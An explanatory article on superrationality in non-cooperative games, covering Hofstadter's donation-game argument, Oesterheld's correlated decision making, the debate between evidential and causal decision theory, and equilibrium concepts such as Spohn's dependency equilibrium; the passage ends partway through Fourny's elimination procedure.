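# Superrationality and compromise utility functions in non-cooperative games

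## Games without agreements, and Hofstadter's argument for cooperating

Superrationality is a way of choosing when people affect one another's results but cannot talk or make binding promises. A superrational player assumes that others who reason in the same way will reach the same choice, and chooses on that basis. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word in his 1983 *Scientific American* columns, which he collected in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). His main examples were symmetric games, which look the same from every player's position. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld extended the idea to players who want different things. He proposed that they all maximise one compromise utility function, a single measure of success built from everyone's goals. Both proposals use the vocabulary of game theory but depart from its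 standard advice.

### Players, strategies and utilities

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for every player under every combination of actions. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave this definition for any finite number of players and called the actions "pure strategies". A combination with one strategy for each player is a strategy profile. Each payoff is a number, called a utility, that measures how much the player values the result. It may stand for money, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* article also mentions winning and feeling guilt as results a player might care about. The payoffs don't have to be selfish either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry points out that people who rationally pursue any goals, even charitable ones, may do worse as a group than if they had not.

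A game is non-cooperative when the players cannot make binding agreements. In Nash's theory each participant acts alone, "without collaboration or communication". In a cooperative game the players may talk and form coalitions, and an umpire enforces their agreements. Players in a non-cooperative game can still help one another if they find a reason to.

A player can use a mixed strategy, which means picking among actions with set probabilities, for instance by tossing a coin. The expected utility of a strategy is found by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. On the standard view, a rational player prefers the option with the highest expected utility.

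The numbers in a utility function are partly arbitrary, because multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding any constant leaves the player's preferences unchanged. Suppose a player assigns utilities of 0, 4 and 10 to three results. A coin toss between the worst and the best has an expected utility of 5, so the player prefers the toss to getting the middle result for certain. Multiplying every utility by 3 and adding 7 gives 7, 19 and 37. The toss now has an expected utility of 22, which is still more than the middle result's 19. Other changes can alter preferences, even if they keep the three results in order. Taking square roots of the original utilities lowers the toss's expected utility to about 1.6 and the middle result's utility to 2, so the player would now prefer the middle result.

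Since each player's utility scale can be stretched or shifted separately, a unit of one player's utility doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of another's. Nash saw no need to assume that payoffs are comparable between players. Comparability becomes important only when someone wants to add different players' utilities, as a compromise utility function requires.

### The donation game

Oesterheld adapted a simple game from Hofstadter's column. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect) without contacting the others. Replying C gives each of the other nineteen $2, while replying D gives the sender $5. They play once, and they care only about their own bank balances, so dollars can stand in for utility.

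If k of the other nineteen reply C, a player gets 2k dollars by replying C and 2k + 5 dollars by replying D.

| Replies | Each C player gets | Each D player gets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 C | $38 | – |
| 19 C, 1 D | $36 | $43 |
| 10 C, 10 D | $18 | $25 |
| 1 C, 19 D | $0 | $7 |
| 20 D | – | $5 |

Whatever k is, D pays $5 more. D therefore strictly dominates C, meaning that it gives the player a higher payoff no matter what the others do. This makes universal defection the only Nash equilibrium, the only combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. J. V. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds that defection has the best guaranteed payoff (here $5, where a cooperator may get nothing), but regards dominance as the strongest argument for defecting.

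Yet universal defection leaves everyone worse off than universal cooperation, which would give each of the twenty players $38 instead of $5. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off, so universal defection is not Pareto optimal. Universal cooperation is Pareto optimal. Each switch from D to C costs the switcher $5 and gives the other players $38 in total, so the combined payoff rises by $33 with every switch and peaks at $760 when everyone cooperates. Because no other outcome has a higher total, any outcome that gave one player more would have to give another less.

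Pareto optimality is a modest standard, though, since the outcome with a lone defector also meets it. Any change to that outcome would reduce the defector's $43. Three defectors get $39 each, but four get only $37 each, which is less than they would have had if everyone had cooperated.

The donation game is a many-person version of the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950 and Albert Tucker named. It meets the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's three conditions for a many-person dilemma: cooperators and defectors both gain when more players cooperate, defection strictly dominates cooperation, and each switch to cooperation raises the total payoff.

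Hofstadter's own letter to twenty friends was a harsher test. Each reply counted as a move in nineteen separate two-person dilemmas. If both players cooperated, each earned $3, and if both defected, each earned $1. If only one defected, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player would have earned $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected, while a lone defector would have earned $95. The gain from defecting in this version grows with the number of other players who cooperate, from $19 when none do to $38 when all do. Most of the friends defected.

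### An answer to work out

Hofstadter thought they had made a mistake. He had asked them to decide by reasoning alone, which he compared to doing arithmetic. Schoolchildren figure out what 507 divided by 13 is rather than choosing it, and two children at opposite ends of the country who do so correctly will both write 39. If reasoning can also find an answer to the question in the letter, everyone who reasons correctly will find the same one. Such people will therefore all play C or all play D. In the donation game, each participant gets $38 if all play C and $5 if all play D. Any participant can see that all C is better, so the answer is C.

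Let u(x, y) be a player's payoff from playing x while all the others play y. In the standard analysis, everyone playing y is an equilibrium if no player can get more than u(y, y) by switching to another strategy while the others keep playing y. Hofstadter instead changes everyone's strategy together and looks for the x with the highest u(x, x).

Expecting people in the same position to act alike is consistent with standard game theory. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects the game's symmetries, and in the donation game that equilibrium is for all twenty players to defect. The dispute is over whether a player who is still deciding may assume that the others will make the same choice.

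The method extends to mixed strategies. If all twenty players choose C with probability p, each expects 38p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 33p dollars, which is highest at p = 1. For the two-person dilemma with his own payoffs, Hofstadter got 1 + 3p − p², which is also highest at p = 1. But if the lone defector's payoff rises from $5 to $10, the formula becomes 1 + 8p − 6p², which is highest at p = 2/3. Superrational players would then defect a third of the time, and each would expect about $3.67 instead of the $3 from certain cooperation.

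According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, players in a symmetric two-person dilemma can't both improve on mutual cooperation by randomizing independently if mutual cooperation gives each of them at least the average of the payoffs to a lone defector and a lone cooperator. Superrational players choose whichever common strategy gives them the highest payoff, which in the donation game is cooperating with certainty.

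Hofstadter's argument treats a participant's choice as evidence about the other replies. To many people this sounds like magic, as if one reply could change the rest. He illustrated the point with envelopes containing other people's answers to the division problem. A pupil who is about to write 49 checks the working and corrects it to 39. The pupil now expects to find 39 in the envelopes too, although their contents have not changed. In the same way, a participant who switches from D to C after further thought should revise expectations about the other replies, even if those replies have already been written.

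He also thought that hoping to be the lone defector is self-defeating. Anyone who plans to profit from the others' cooperation is counting on nineteen equally capable people to miss a thought that he himself just found compelling. He compared this to two friends with the same taste in music. One can't attend both of two concerts, so he chooses the one he prefers and hopes his friend will go to the other and report on it. The more similar their tastes, the more useful the report would be, but the less likely the friend is to choose that concert.

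For this argument to work, the participants must not only be rational but also rely on the others being rational, on the others relying on that in turn, and so on without end. Hofstadter expressed this regress in a recursive definition, in which superrational thinkers take into account that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers. Standard game theory makes a comparable assumption, common knowledge of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the dominance argument doesn't need this assumption, because a player who knows only their own payoffs can see that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the others do.

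The argument's weak point is its final comparison with arithmetic, which assumes that the problem has a unique rational answer. A believer in dominance can grant that all rational players will answer alike and still hold that the answer is D, because D pays more whatever the others choose. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician who specialised in logic, said that the problem was a paradox with no rational solution, and that he would therefore defect. Hofstadter objected that defecting did not follow, which is a fair reply to Wolf but does not prove that a unique answer exists.

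The argument predates its name. Howard credits it to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who proposed it in 1966 but did not press it, and notes that Lawrence Davis discussed it in a philosophy journal in 1977. Howard also explains it with arithmetic, using the example of two good students who are given the same sum to calculate.

### Common rationality and similar thinking

Oesterheld separates two versions of the donation game that differ only in what the letter tells the participants about one another. In the version with common rationality, it tells them that they were all picked for being highly rational. None of them yet knows what the rational reply is, but each knows that careful reasoning will lead them all to it. This is close to Hofstadter's set-up. It requires one reply to be the rational one, and Oesterheld thinks it unlikely that C and D are exactly equally rational.

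In the version with similarity, the letter tells the participants that they think alike about strange problems of this kind. The clearest case is a game among exact copies of one person in identical circumstances. If the copies decide deterministically, they must all give the same reply, so each in effect decides whether all twenty play C or all twenty play D. If the copies instead differ slightly, because one has forgotten a childhood memory, another is better at basketball, and a third gets the letter in a different typeface, their replies are still very likely to match, but no longer certain to. The connection weakens as the differences grow, but stays strong as long as the differences do not affect how anyone reasons about the game.

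The argument from similarity works even if the players reason incorrectly. Two pupils with the same bad habit in long division will make the same mistake, so each one's result is still a good guide to the other's. Similarity also comes in degrees, while common rationality gives either a perfect match or none. Oesterheld prefers to argue from similarity, which he considers more rigorous and easier to apply when no authority can vouch for everyone's rationality. He treats common rationality as the special case of perfect correlation. Even with such a letter, he writes, he would not think of his own decision as determining the others' with near certainty, and he believes that the conditions for superrationality usually fail among people on Earth.

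Hofstadter used both ideas, common rationality and similarity between people, without separating them. The division problem illustrates common rationality. But he also imagined two distant American counties that vote alike in election after election because similar pressures act on similar people, and in his September column he told readers that "to sample yourself is to sample the field". Such similarity gives a person some reason to expect that others will tend to choose as they do, but it cannot show that all twenty replies must match.

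In the donation game, it is clear what a matching reply would be, because everyone has the same two options with the same payoffs and wants the same kind of thing. It is less clear if one player's C is worth $2 to each of the others and another's is worth $20, or if one player wants to fund a hospital and another a theatre. People who reason alike may still reach the same conclusion, but it can't simply be "play C", and they need a common standard for how much each should give up for the others' goals.

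Even in a symmetric game, it may be wrong for all players to make the same choice. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, twenty people may each claim a prize, which is paid only if exactly one of them does. Nobody wins if they all claim it or all hold back, so people who think alike would need a way for one of them to act differently from the rest.

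## When one player's choice is evidence about another's

A player can defend cooperation in the donation game without assuming that the game has a single rational answer. The defence has three premises:

1. The players reason alike about this problem.
2. A player who chooses C therefore has reason to think it likelier that the others choose C.
3. A rational choice takes that evidence into account.

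Whether the players reason alike, and how much one choice reveals about another, depends on who is playing. Philosophers have disagreed about whether it is rational to act on such evidence since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969.

### How much correlation cooperation needs

The probabilities in this argument are degrees of belief, not observed frequencies. Oesterheld points out that if two similar players always made the same decision, the data would show no correlation, because neither choice ever varied. The argument requires that someone who knows neither choice would become more confident about one after learning the other.

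Let p be the probability that another player cooperates given that this player cooperates, and q the same probability given that this player defects. In the donation game, the other nineteen players can give a player $38 in total, and cooperating means forgoing $5. The expected payoff is therefore 38p from cooperating and 38q + 5 from defecting, so cooperating is better when the gap p − q exceeds 5/38, or about 0.13. More generally, cooperating is better when the gap times the total benefit that others can give exceeds the player's own cost.

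| Chance another cooperates if the player does (p) | Chance another cooperates if the player defects (q) | Gap | Expected payoff from C | Expected payoff from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | $38.00 | $5.00 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.20 | $22.80 | $20.20 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.15 | $7.60 | $6.90 |
| 55% | 45% | 0.10 | $20.90 | $22.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | $19.00 | $24.00 |

A player who expects few others to cooperate may still have a reason to cooperate if the gap is wide enough. The gap also doesn't have to be the same for every other player. Suppose some of the nineteen are exact copies of the player and the rest have nothing in common with the player. With two copies, choosing C goes with an extra $4 in gifts, which doesn't cover the $5 cost. With three copies, it goes with an extra $6, which more than covers it.

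The threshold is this simple only because defecting always gains the same $5. In Hofstadter's two-person dilemma, defecting gains $2 against a cooperator and $1 against a defector, so the expected payoffs are 3p from C and 1 + 4q from D. A gap of 0.4 between p and q can then favor either choice. If p is 0.4 and q is 0, C earns $1.20 and D earns $1, but if p is 1 and q is 0.6, C earns $3 and D earns $3.40.

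In larger groups, a weaker correlation is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. If a hundred others could each give $2, the gap would only have to exceed 0.025. Oesterheld is mainly interested in far larger groups, made up of civilisations scattered across a vast universe or multiverse. A gap of 0.01 is worth only 38 cents in the twenty-player game, but among a billion players it would mean ten million more expected cooperators.

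### Which choices correlate

Near-copies easily pass the threshold. For people who merely resemble one another, much depends on why they act. Someone who bandages a wounded arm to stop the bleeding gets evidence about what other wounded people will do, but has no reason to expect unwounded people to bandage their arms. Oesterheld concludes that acting for a particular reason is no evidence about the actions of people who don't know or care about that reason.

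The rule also applies to superrationality. If a player faces nineteen people who make fun of the idea, cooperating on superrational grounds gives the player no reason to expect them to cooperate, however intelligent they are.

The rule also explains why a player can't pick the policy that suits them best and expect everyone to follow it. Oesterheld imagines a participant called Dennis who would like the rational policy to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players have no reason to favour Dennis, but they share his wish to be the exception, so his reasoning makes it more likely that another participant, Dana, will exempt herself in the same way.

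No one has a general method for working out how strongly two people's decisions correlate, and Oesterheld suspects that no simple one exists. He compares the difficulty to that of identifying the maxim, or general rule, behind an action in Kant's ethics. A real player can therefore only roughly estimate the gap to compare with the exact threshold of 0.13.

Some players' choices might even be negatively correlated, so that one player's cooperation is evidence against another's. Oesterheld thinks this is rare. Suppose someone believes that 0.1% of those who have considered superrational cooperation practise it, and then learns that one randomly chosen member of the group does. They would naturally raise their estimate slightly. Lowering it would make sense only if many people reasoned alike and then did the opposite of what they had concluded, a habit that evolution is unlikely to have favoured.

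There is also a mathematical limit on how negatively correlated players' choices can be. If player 1 always does the opposite of player 2, and player 2 always does the opposite of player 3, then players 1 and 3 always match. More generally, if we score C as 1 and D as 0, the average covariance between pairs of n players can't be lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), because the variance of the total score can't be negative. The average covariance can be as high as 1/4. If each player is equally likely to choose C or D, the gap is four times the covariance, so among twenty players the average gap can be as high as 1 but no lower than −1/19, or about −0.05. An individual player could have a lower gap, but would need some reason to think so.

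### The devious postal worker

Even when players think exactly alike, one player's choice can stop being evidence about the others' choices once that player learns what they will do. In Oesterheld's example, a participant takes a postcard marked C, for cooperate, to the post office. The postal worker, who has learned to predict replies to these games almost perfectly, says that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect and offers the participant a chance to change the answer.

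If the prediction is reliable, C will earn $2 and D will earn $7. The participant's own choice is no longer useful evidence about the others, because the expected number of cooperators is now about the same whether the participant cooperates or defects. The participant therefore switches to D.

The participant realises only afterwards that everyone else had the same conversation. They all heard that most of the others would defect, and most of them defected as a result. Hearing that most would cooperate would have had the same effect, because D gives a higher payoff whatever the others do. Any one player would benefit from hearing the prediction in private, but everyone loses when everyone hears it. Oesterheld sums this up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power", a phrase adapted from the writer Paul Almond.

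A player can avoid the trap by committing to a reply before going to the post office. The player could plan to send C whatever the postal worker says, or plan to listen first and then decide. The player doesn't yet know anything about the other replies, so the choice of plan is still evidence about which plan similar players will choose. If they all commit to C, an accurate postal worker will report only cooperation and each player will get $38, compared with $5 each if they all listen first and end up defecting.

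Oesterheld shows that information can be similarly harmful when there are no other players to correlate with. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor named Omega tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the player $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the player would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a plan to pay has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), but once the player knows the coin landed tails, paying costs $100 and brings nothing in return.

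A player is updateless if they follow the plan that was best before they learned their own position. Such a player still responds to new information. A good plan for eating an apple includes throwing it away if it tastes foul, so an updateless player would do that like anyone else. An updateless player acts differently only in unusual cases, where they would have wanted to rule out a certain response in advance. For example, they pay Omega after tails and send the postcard marked C.

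However, if the eighteen defectors would have defected in any case, the updateless player who sends C has given up $5 for nothing. The plan was worth choosing only if enough of the others were likely to choose it too. It is also unclear why someone who never thought of committing should act as if they had committed. Oesterheld mentions several arguments that they should, but regards these as less well established than the case for committing in advance.

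### Causal, evidential and functional decision theory

The argument still needs the premise that a rational player takes the evidence into account. Three theories of rational choice treat that evidence differently.

Under evidential decision theory, a player judges each option by the outcome they expect given that they choose it. The player uses p to calculate the payoff from C and q to calculate the payoff from D, which gives the threshold of 0.13.

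Under causal decision theory, a player considers only what each option would cause. One reply can't influence another, so the player uses the same probability of cooperation, s, in both calculations. C is worth 38s and D is worth 38s + 5, so D is better by $5 however alike the players are.

Functional decision theory treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure. The player chooses the output that would have the best results, given that every copy of the procedure will produce the same one. Exact copies therefore cooperate. Supporters of the theory seem to want near-copies, which run slightly different procedures, to cooperate as well, but there is no agreed formal account of how far this link between choices extends to them.

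Superrationality works under most alternatives to causal decision theory, so Oesterheld doesn't tie it to any one of them. Causal decision theorists can sometimes reach the same result by committing early enough. In one of his examples, Omega announces that it will copy a player atom by atom overnight and make the copies play the donation game in the morning, for a thousand times the usual stakes. It also leaves the player a book on how to commit to any action by self-hypnosis. A causal decision theorist should read the book and commit to cooperating, because the copies don't exist yet and the commitment will cause all of them to cooperate. If Omega had already made the copies, committing would not influence them, and the causal decision theorist would have no reason to do it.

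### Lewis's case for defecting

The philosopher David Lewis defended defection even between players who are certain to choose alike. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) began with Newcomb's problem, which Nozick had made famous. A player may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

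Lewis then described a prisoner's dilemma with the same sums of money. Each of two separated people can take $1,000 or leave it, and leaving it causes the other to receive $1 million. So each player gets the million only if the other leaves the thousand, whereas in Newcomb's problem the player gets it only if someone predicts that the player will leave the thousand.

He removed this difference in stages. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. There doesn't have to be a prediction at all, only some process whose outcome could support one. A replica of the player facing the same choice would be such a process, and another person in the same position is a kind of replica, though perhaps a poor one. A prisoner's dilemma is therefore two Newcomb problems side by side.

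The replica doesn't have to be a good one for the theories to disagree. Lewis averaged the probability that the replica's choice matches if the player takes the thousand and the probability that it matches if the player leaves it. Evidential reasoning favours leaving the thousand when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, the average has to exceed only 0.5005. Lewis's condition is equivalent to the gap condition, because the average equals (1 + gap)/2 and so exceeds (1 + r)/2 exactly when the gap is greater than r. In the donation game r is 5/38, so a player's choice has to match another's more than about 56.6% of the time.

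Lewis himself would take the thousand however reliable the replica was, because the player's choice doesn't affect whether they receive the million, and taking the thousand makes them $1,000 richer either way. The same argument applies to the donation game. Suppose the other nineteen replies are already in the post and a friend of the player has read them. Whatever the replies are, the friend will hope that the player sends D, because D adds $5 to a sum that is already fixed. The player can predict this advice without seeing the replies, and it seems odd to reject advice that a well-informed friend is certain to give.

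An evidential decision theorist can accept that D pays $5 more for any given number of other cooperators. But the player doesn't know that number, and should expect it to be higher after choosing C than after choosing D. If the players are exact copies, they each get $5 if they follow the friend's advice and $38 if they ignore it. In Lewis's version, perfect replicas each get $1 million if they leave the thousand and $1,000 if they take it.

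Causal decision theorists accept these figures for what each kind of player will earn, but they don't think a player should credit those earnings to the choice itself. They regard a high expected payoff from C as good news about money the player will get anyway, and see no reason to pay $5 for that news.

Leslie (1991) thought that Lewis had not accepted the force of his own points. He imagined a universe with two matching halves, where everyone has an exact double. A person who throws a stone in one half can be sure that their double throws one in the other. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" the second throw, and considered it just as good as true causation for making sure that things get done. Someone who wants a bird killed in the other half need only throw a stone in the right way in their own.

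The example is persuasive because the double must act the same way. It gives less support to cooperation between ordinary people. A participant whose gap is 0.2 has passed the evidential threshold, but their choice does not guarantee how anyone else will reply.

### The fallacy of the twins

The economist Ken Binmore calls the argument from similarity the fallacy of the twins. He accepts that two rational players in a symmetric game will make the same choice, but denies that either may therefore consider only the outcomes in which they match. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) argues that a game theorist in any game can only make "his best reply to the strategies chosen by the other players". In a prisoner's dilemma the best reply to any strategy is to defect, so rational twins will match by both defecting. If something forced them to match, they would no longer be making separate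 choices and the game would not be a prisoner's dilemma.

Binmore is right that rational players could all make the same choice by defecting. Defenders of superrationality also need to claim that a player who is still deciding may treat their own choice as evidence about the others' choices. Binmore's best-reply rule doesn't refute this claim, because the rule assumes that players should hold the others' strategies fixed while comparing their own options, and the dispute is about whether similar players should do that.

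Similar players in a donation game can make the same choice without being forced to, by reaching the same answer separately, as Hofstadter's schoolchildren do. Each player still has both options, and the game still includes payoffs for not matching, even if no one expects to receive them.

The economist Robert Sugden (1991) raised a related doubt about standard game theory. A rational player is supposed to treat an opponent's acts as uncertain facts about the world, like the weather, while also recognising that the opponent is rational in the same sense. Sugden asked whether a player can coherently do both. If not, the case for the best-reply rule is weaker, but it doesn't follow that cooperation is rational.

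Philosophers also dispute whether Lewis was right to merge the two puzzles. In *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, Badici (2023) discusses the objection that Lewis overlooked differences in what the players know. The description of Newcomb's problem includes the predictor's reliability, while an ordinary prisoner's dilemma doesn't specify how alike the prisoners are. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez sees a deeper conflict between what a player has to believe in each case. Newcomb's problem is puzzling only if the player is confident that the prediction will match their choice, and it is debatable whether a player with that confidence still faces all four outcomes of a prisoner's dilemma. The donation game with similarity avoids the first difficulty because the letter tells the participants that they think alike.

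### Medical cases

Critics of evidential reasoning often argue that it leads to bad decisions about health. Oesterheld discusses an example by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory, in which a gene makes people likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, even though chewing gum protects against abscesses.

| | Has the gene | Lacks the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% die | 8% die |
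| Doesn't chew gum | 99% die | 11% die |

Chewing gum makes everyone safer, whether or not they have the gene. But suppose that 95% of chewers have the gene and only 5% of non-chewers do. About 85% of chewers would then die of abscesses, compared with about 15% of non-chewers. A person who treated chewing as evidence of having the gene would give up the protection of gum to avoid bad news. The table has the same structure as the donation game, where D is better for any given number of cooperators even though cooperators may do better on average. The critic asks why sending C isn't foolish if avoiding gum is.

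One reply is that the two correlations have different sources. The gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses, while the replies in the donation game match because the same reasoning leads to the same conclusion. Under some theories, including Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and a variant of causal decision theory by Wolfgang Spohn, an agent takes account of the second kind of connection but not the first, so it chews gum and cooperates with copies of itself. The distinction is clear for computers running the same program but less clear for people, who may think alike because of a shared education, which is a common cause like the gene.

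Another reply is that even evidential decision theorists can chew gum. The gene presumably works by giving people a craving, and the people in the study didn't know that gum would protect them. Someone who has read the study and decides based on its figures has a different reason for their choice, so that choice is little evidence about the gene. Oesterheld compares this to a wet lawn, which is no evidence of rain to someone who knows that the sprinkler has been on.

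This defence could weaken the case for cooperation if a player applied it there. A participant who already feels sure of choosing C can learn most of what there is to learn about how similar people will choose from that feeling, so sending C may add little evidence. The choice provides the strongest evidence for a player who has not yet worked out what to do, which is how Hofstadter described his participants.

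### What philosophers think

The most recent PhilPapers survey, reported in Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, covered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers and found no majority on Newcomb's problem among philosophers as a whole. Not all of them answered this question, and the breakdown by specialism in *2020 PhilPapers Survey results* leaves out those who skipped it or didn't know the problem well enough.

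| Group | Number | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists | 48 | 21% | 73% |

Taking both boxes is the causal answer and corresponds to defecting, so the specialists lean heavily against the reasoning behind superrationality. Oesterheld wrote before this survey but knew that an earlier one had shown a similar pattern, and still found the arguments against causal decision theory much more convincing than those for it. However, the survey asked about Newcomb's problem, and some philosophers think the evidential answer is more intuitive in a prisoner's dilemma between similar players.

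## Equilibrium concepts for players whose choices depend on each other

A player can use evidential reasoning to decide whether to cooperate, given how strongly the players' choices correlate. But the other players are reasoning too, so a complete account must show that everyone's choices and beliefs are consistent with each other. Game theorists call such a combination of choices and beliefs an equilibrium. Nash equilibrium assumes that the other players' choices don't change when one player switches. Theorists have proposed equilibria without that assumption for players who reason alike.

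### Dependency equilibrium

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had long defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but changed his mind. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, Spohn (2003) set out to show that cooperation can be rational even in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

Spohn starts with a joint probability distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of the players' actions. The probabilities are beliefs about what the players will do, and they determine how likely each of Bob's actions is given Ann's action. He lets these conditional probabilities vary with Ann's action, whereas in a Nash equilibrium they are the same whatever she does.

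A joint distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every action with a positive probability gives its player the highest conditional expected payoff. Write P(b | a) for the probability that Bob plays b given that Ann plays a, and u(a, b) for Ann's payoff. Then for every action a that Ann might play, and every alternative a′,

Σ P(b | a) u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) u(a′, b),

where the sums run over Bob's actions. The same must hold for Bob.

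This version fails if a′ has probability zero, because P(b | a′) then involves dividing by zero. If Ann is certain to cooperate, her conditional payoff from defecting is undefined. Spohn therefore uses a sequence of distributions that converges to the one being tested, where each distribution in the sequence gives every combination of actions a positive probability. The inequality must hold between the limits of the conditional payoffs. A distribution is a dependency equilibrium if at least one such sequence exists.

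In Spohn's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Put probability 1 − ε on both cooperating and ε on both defecting, where ε is a small positive number. The conditional payoffs are then:

- from cooperating, 2(1 − ε)/(1 − ε) = 2
- from defecting, 1ε/ε = 1

These payoffs don't depend on ε, so they stay at 2 and 1 as ε goes to zero. In this limit, the distribution puts probability 1 on mutual cooperation, which is therefore a dependency equilibrium.

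Strictly, Spohn's definition also requires the two mismatched outcomes to have positive probability. If each has probability ε², the payoff from defecting is (1 + 3ε)/(1 + ε), which still goes to 1, and the payoff from cooperating still goes to 2. Treutlein's (2023) definition in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* requires only that every action have positive probability, so the simpler sequence satisfies it.

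The result depends on the choice of sequence. Suppose instead that each player defects with probability ε independently of the other. This sequence also converges to certain mutual cooperation, but now cooperating gives an expected payoff of 2 − 2ε and defecting gives 3 − 2ε, so defecting is always better by 1. The two sequences differ only in what a defection would indicate about the other player, and Spohn's definition doesn't determine which of them the players should believe. He argues that the players' decisions can depend on each other without any mysterious influence between them, because the decisions may have a common cause.

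The players can also be uncertain whether they will cooperate. For any x between 0 and 1, Spohn found a dependency equilibrium of this game in which each player cooperates with probability x and expects a payoff of 1 + x. Both players defect when x is 0, and both cooperate when x is 1. If x is 1/2, both cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates has probability 1/8. Each player's expected payoff is then 1.5 conditional on either action.

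### What the folk theorem permits

Treutlein extended dependency equilibria to games with any number of players, who may be unsure what the others want. He proved that if the players' actions are independent in every distribution in the sequence, the dependency equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Superrational players who see no connection between their choices therefore have no equilibria beyond the Nash equilibria. Independence in the final distribution alone is not enough. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be a dependency equilibrium, but it is not a Nash equilibrium. The actions are still independent in its final distribution, because both players are certain to cooperate.

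His other main result is a folk theorem, which is a result showing that an equilibrium concept allows a wide range of outcomes. For any Nash equilibrium, every strategy profile without randomising that gives each player at least as much is a dependency equilibrium. Spohn had proved this for two players.

The proof generalises the calculation with ε. The players are almost certain to follow the better profile, but there is a small probability that they follow the Nash equilibrium instead. A player who departs from the better profile should then expect the others to play their Nash strategies. Against those strategies, the player can't get more than the Nash payoff, and the better profile gives at least that much.

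The theorem also covers players with different goals. In one of Treutlein's examples, each player is equally likely to have either of two goals. A player can do something worth 2 to each goal, or something worth 3 to their own goal and nothing to the other. With two players, each can expect 4 if both help and 4.5 if both are selfish, because the other player may share their goal. Helping is therefore not an equilibrium, even if the players' choices are perfectly correlated. With ten other players, each can expect 22 if everyone helps and 18 if everyone is selfish, so everyone helping becomes a dependency equilibrium.

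However, the theorem also permits many outcomes that superrational players would not want. In the twenty-player donation game, the Nash equilibrium gives everyone $5. If four players cooperate, each of them gets $6 and each defector gets $13, so everyone does better than in the Nash equilibrium. Everyone also does better with more than four cooperators. Of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of replies, all but the 1,350 with one, two or three cooperators are dependency equilibria.

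One of these equilibria is the outcome Dennis hoped for, in which he defects and the other nineteen cooperate. It is stable if everyone believes that any departure from it, including cooperation by Dennis, would coincide with general defection. People who merely think alike have no reason to believe that, but the definition allows it. Dependency equilibrium thus shows that cooperation can be consistent with rational choice, but does not determine which form of cooperation the players should expect. The Nash bargaining solution, a rule for dividing gains that Treutlein considers promising, is one of many dependency equilibria.

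The donation game is typical in this respect. According to *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025), the equations for dependency equilibria typically have a high-dimensional set of solutions, while Nash equilibria are isolated points. The paper develops an intermediate concept, in which a graph specifies which players' choices depend on one another.

Another way to narrow the range is to specify what one player's change of strategy indicates about the others' choices. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) does this for symmetric games. Each player assigns a probability b to each other player making the same switch. A strategy used by all players is a similarity equilibrium if no player expects to gain by switching, given b. This is a Nash equilibrium when b is 0 and the best shared strategy, as in Hofstadter's method, when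 b is 1.

In the donation game, a player who switches to D when everyone is cooperating expects 38(1 − b) + 5 dollars instead of 38. Universal cooperation is therefore stable if b is at least 5/38, the same threshold as for the gap between p and q. Above that threshold, universal defection is unstable, because a player who switches to C expects 38b dollars, which is more than $5.

In other games, players whose similarity is below 1 may earn less than the best common strategy would give them. Kundu and colleagues proved that the shortfall can't exceed (1 − bⁿ⁻¹) times the difference between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs, where b is the similarity and n is the number of players. This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of players grows. For twenty players with a similarity of 0.95, it allows a shortfall of up to 62% of that difference.

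### Perfectly transparent equilibrium

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) proposed an equilibrium concept that leaves at most one outcome and also applies to asymmetric games. Fourny assumes that all players are rational and predict one another correctly, and that this would still be true if any of them had chosen differently. A player considering a different choice therefore can't treat the others' choices as fixed. He also assumes that players don't randomise and that no player is indifferent between two outcomes.

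The equilibrium is what remains after repeated elimination:

1. Find the worst payoff that each of a player's actions could bring. The highest of these is the payoff that the player can guarantee.
2. Delete every outcome that gives any player less than their guarantee.
3. Recalculate the guarantees from the remaining outcomes, and repeat until nothing changes.

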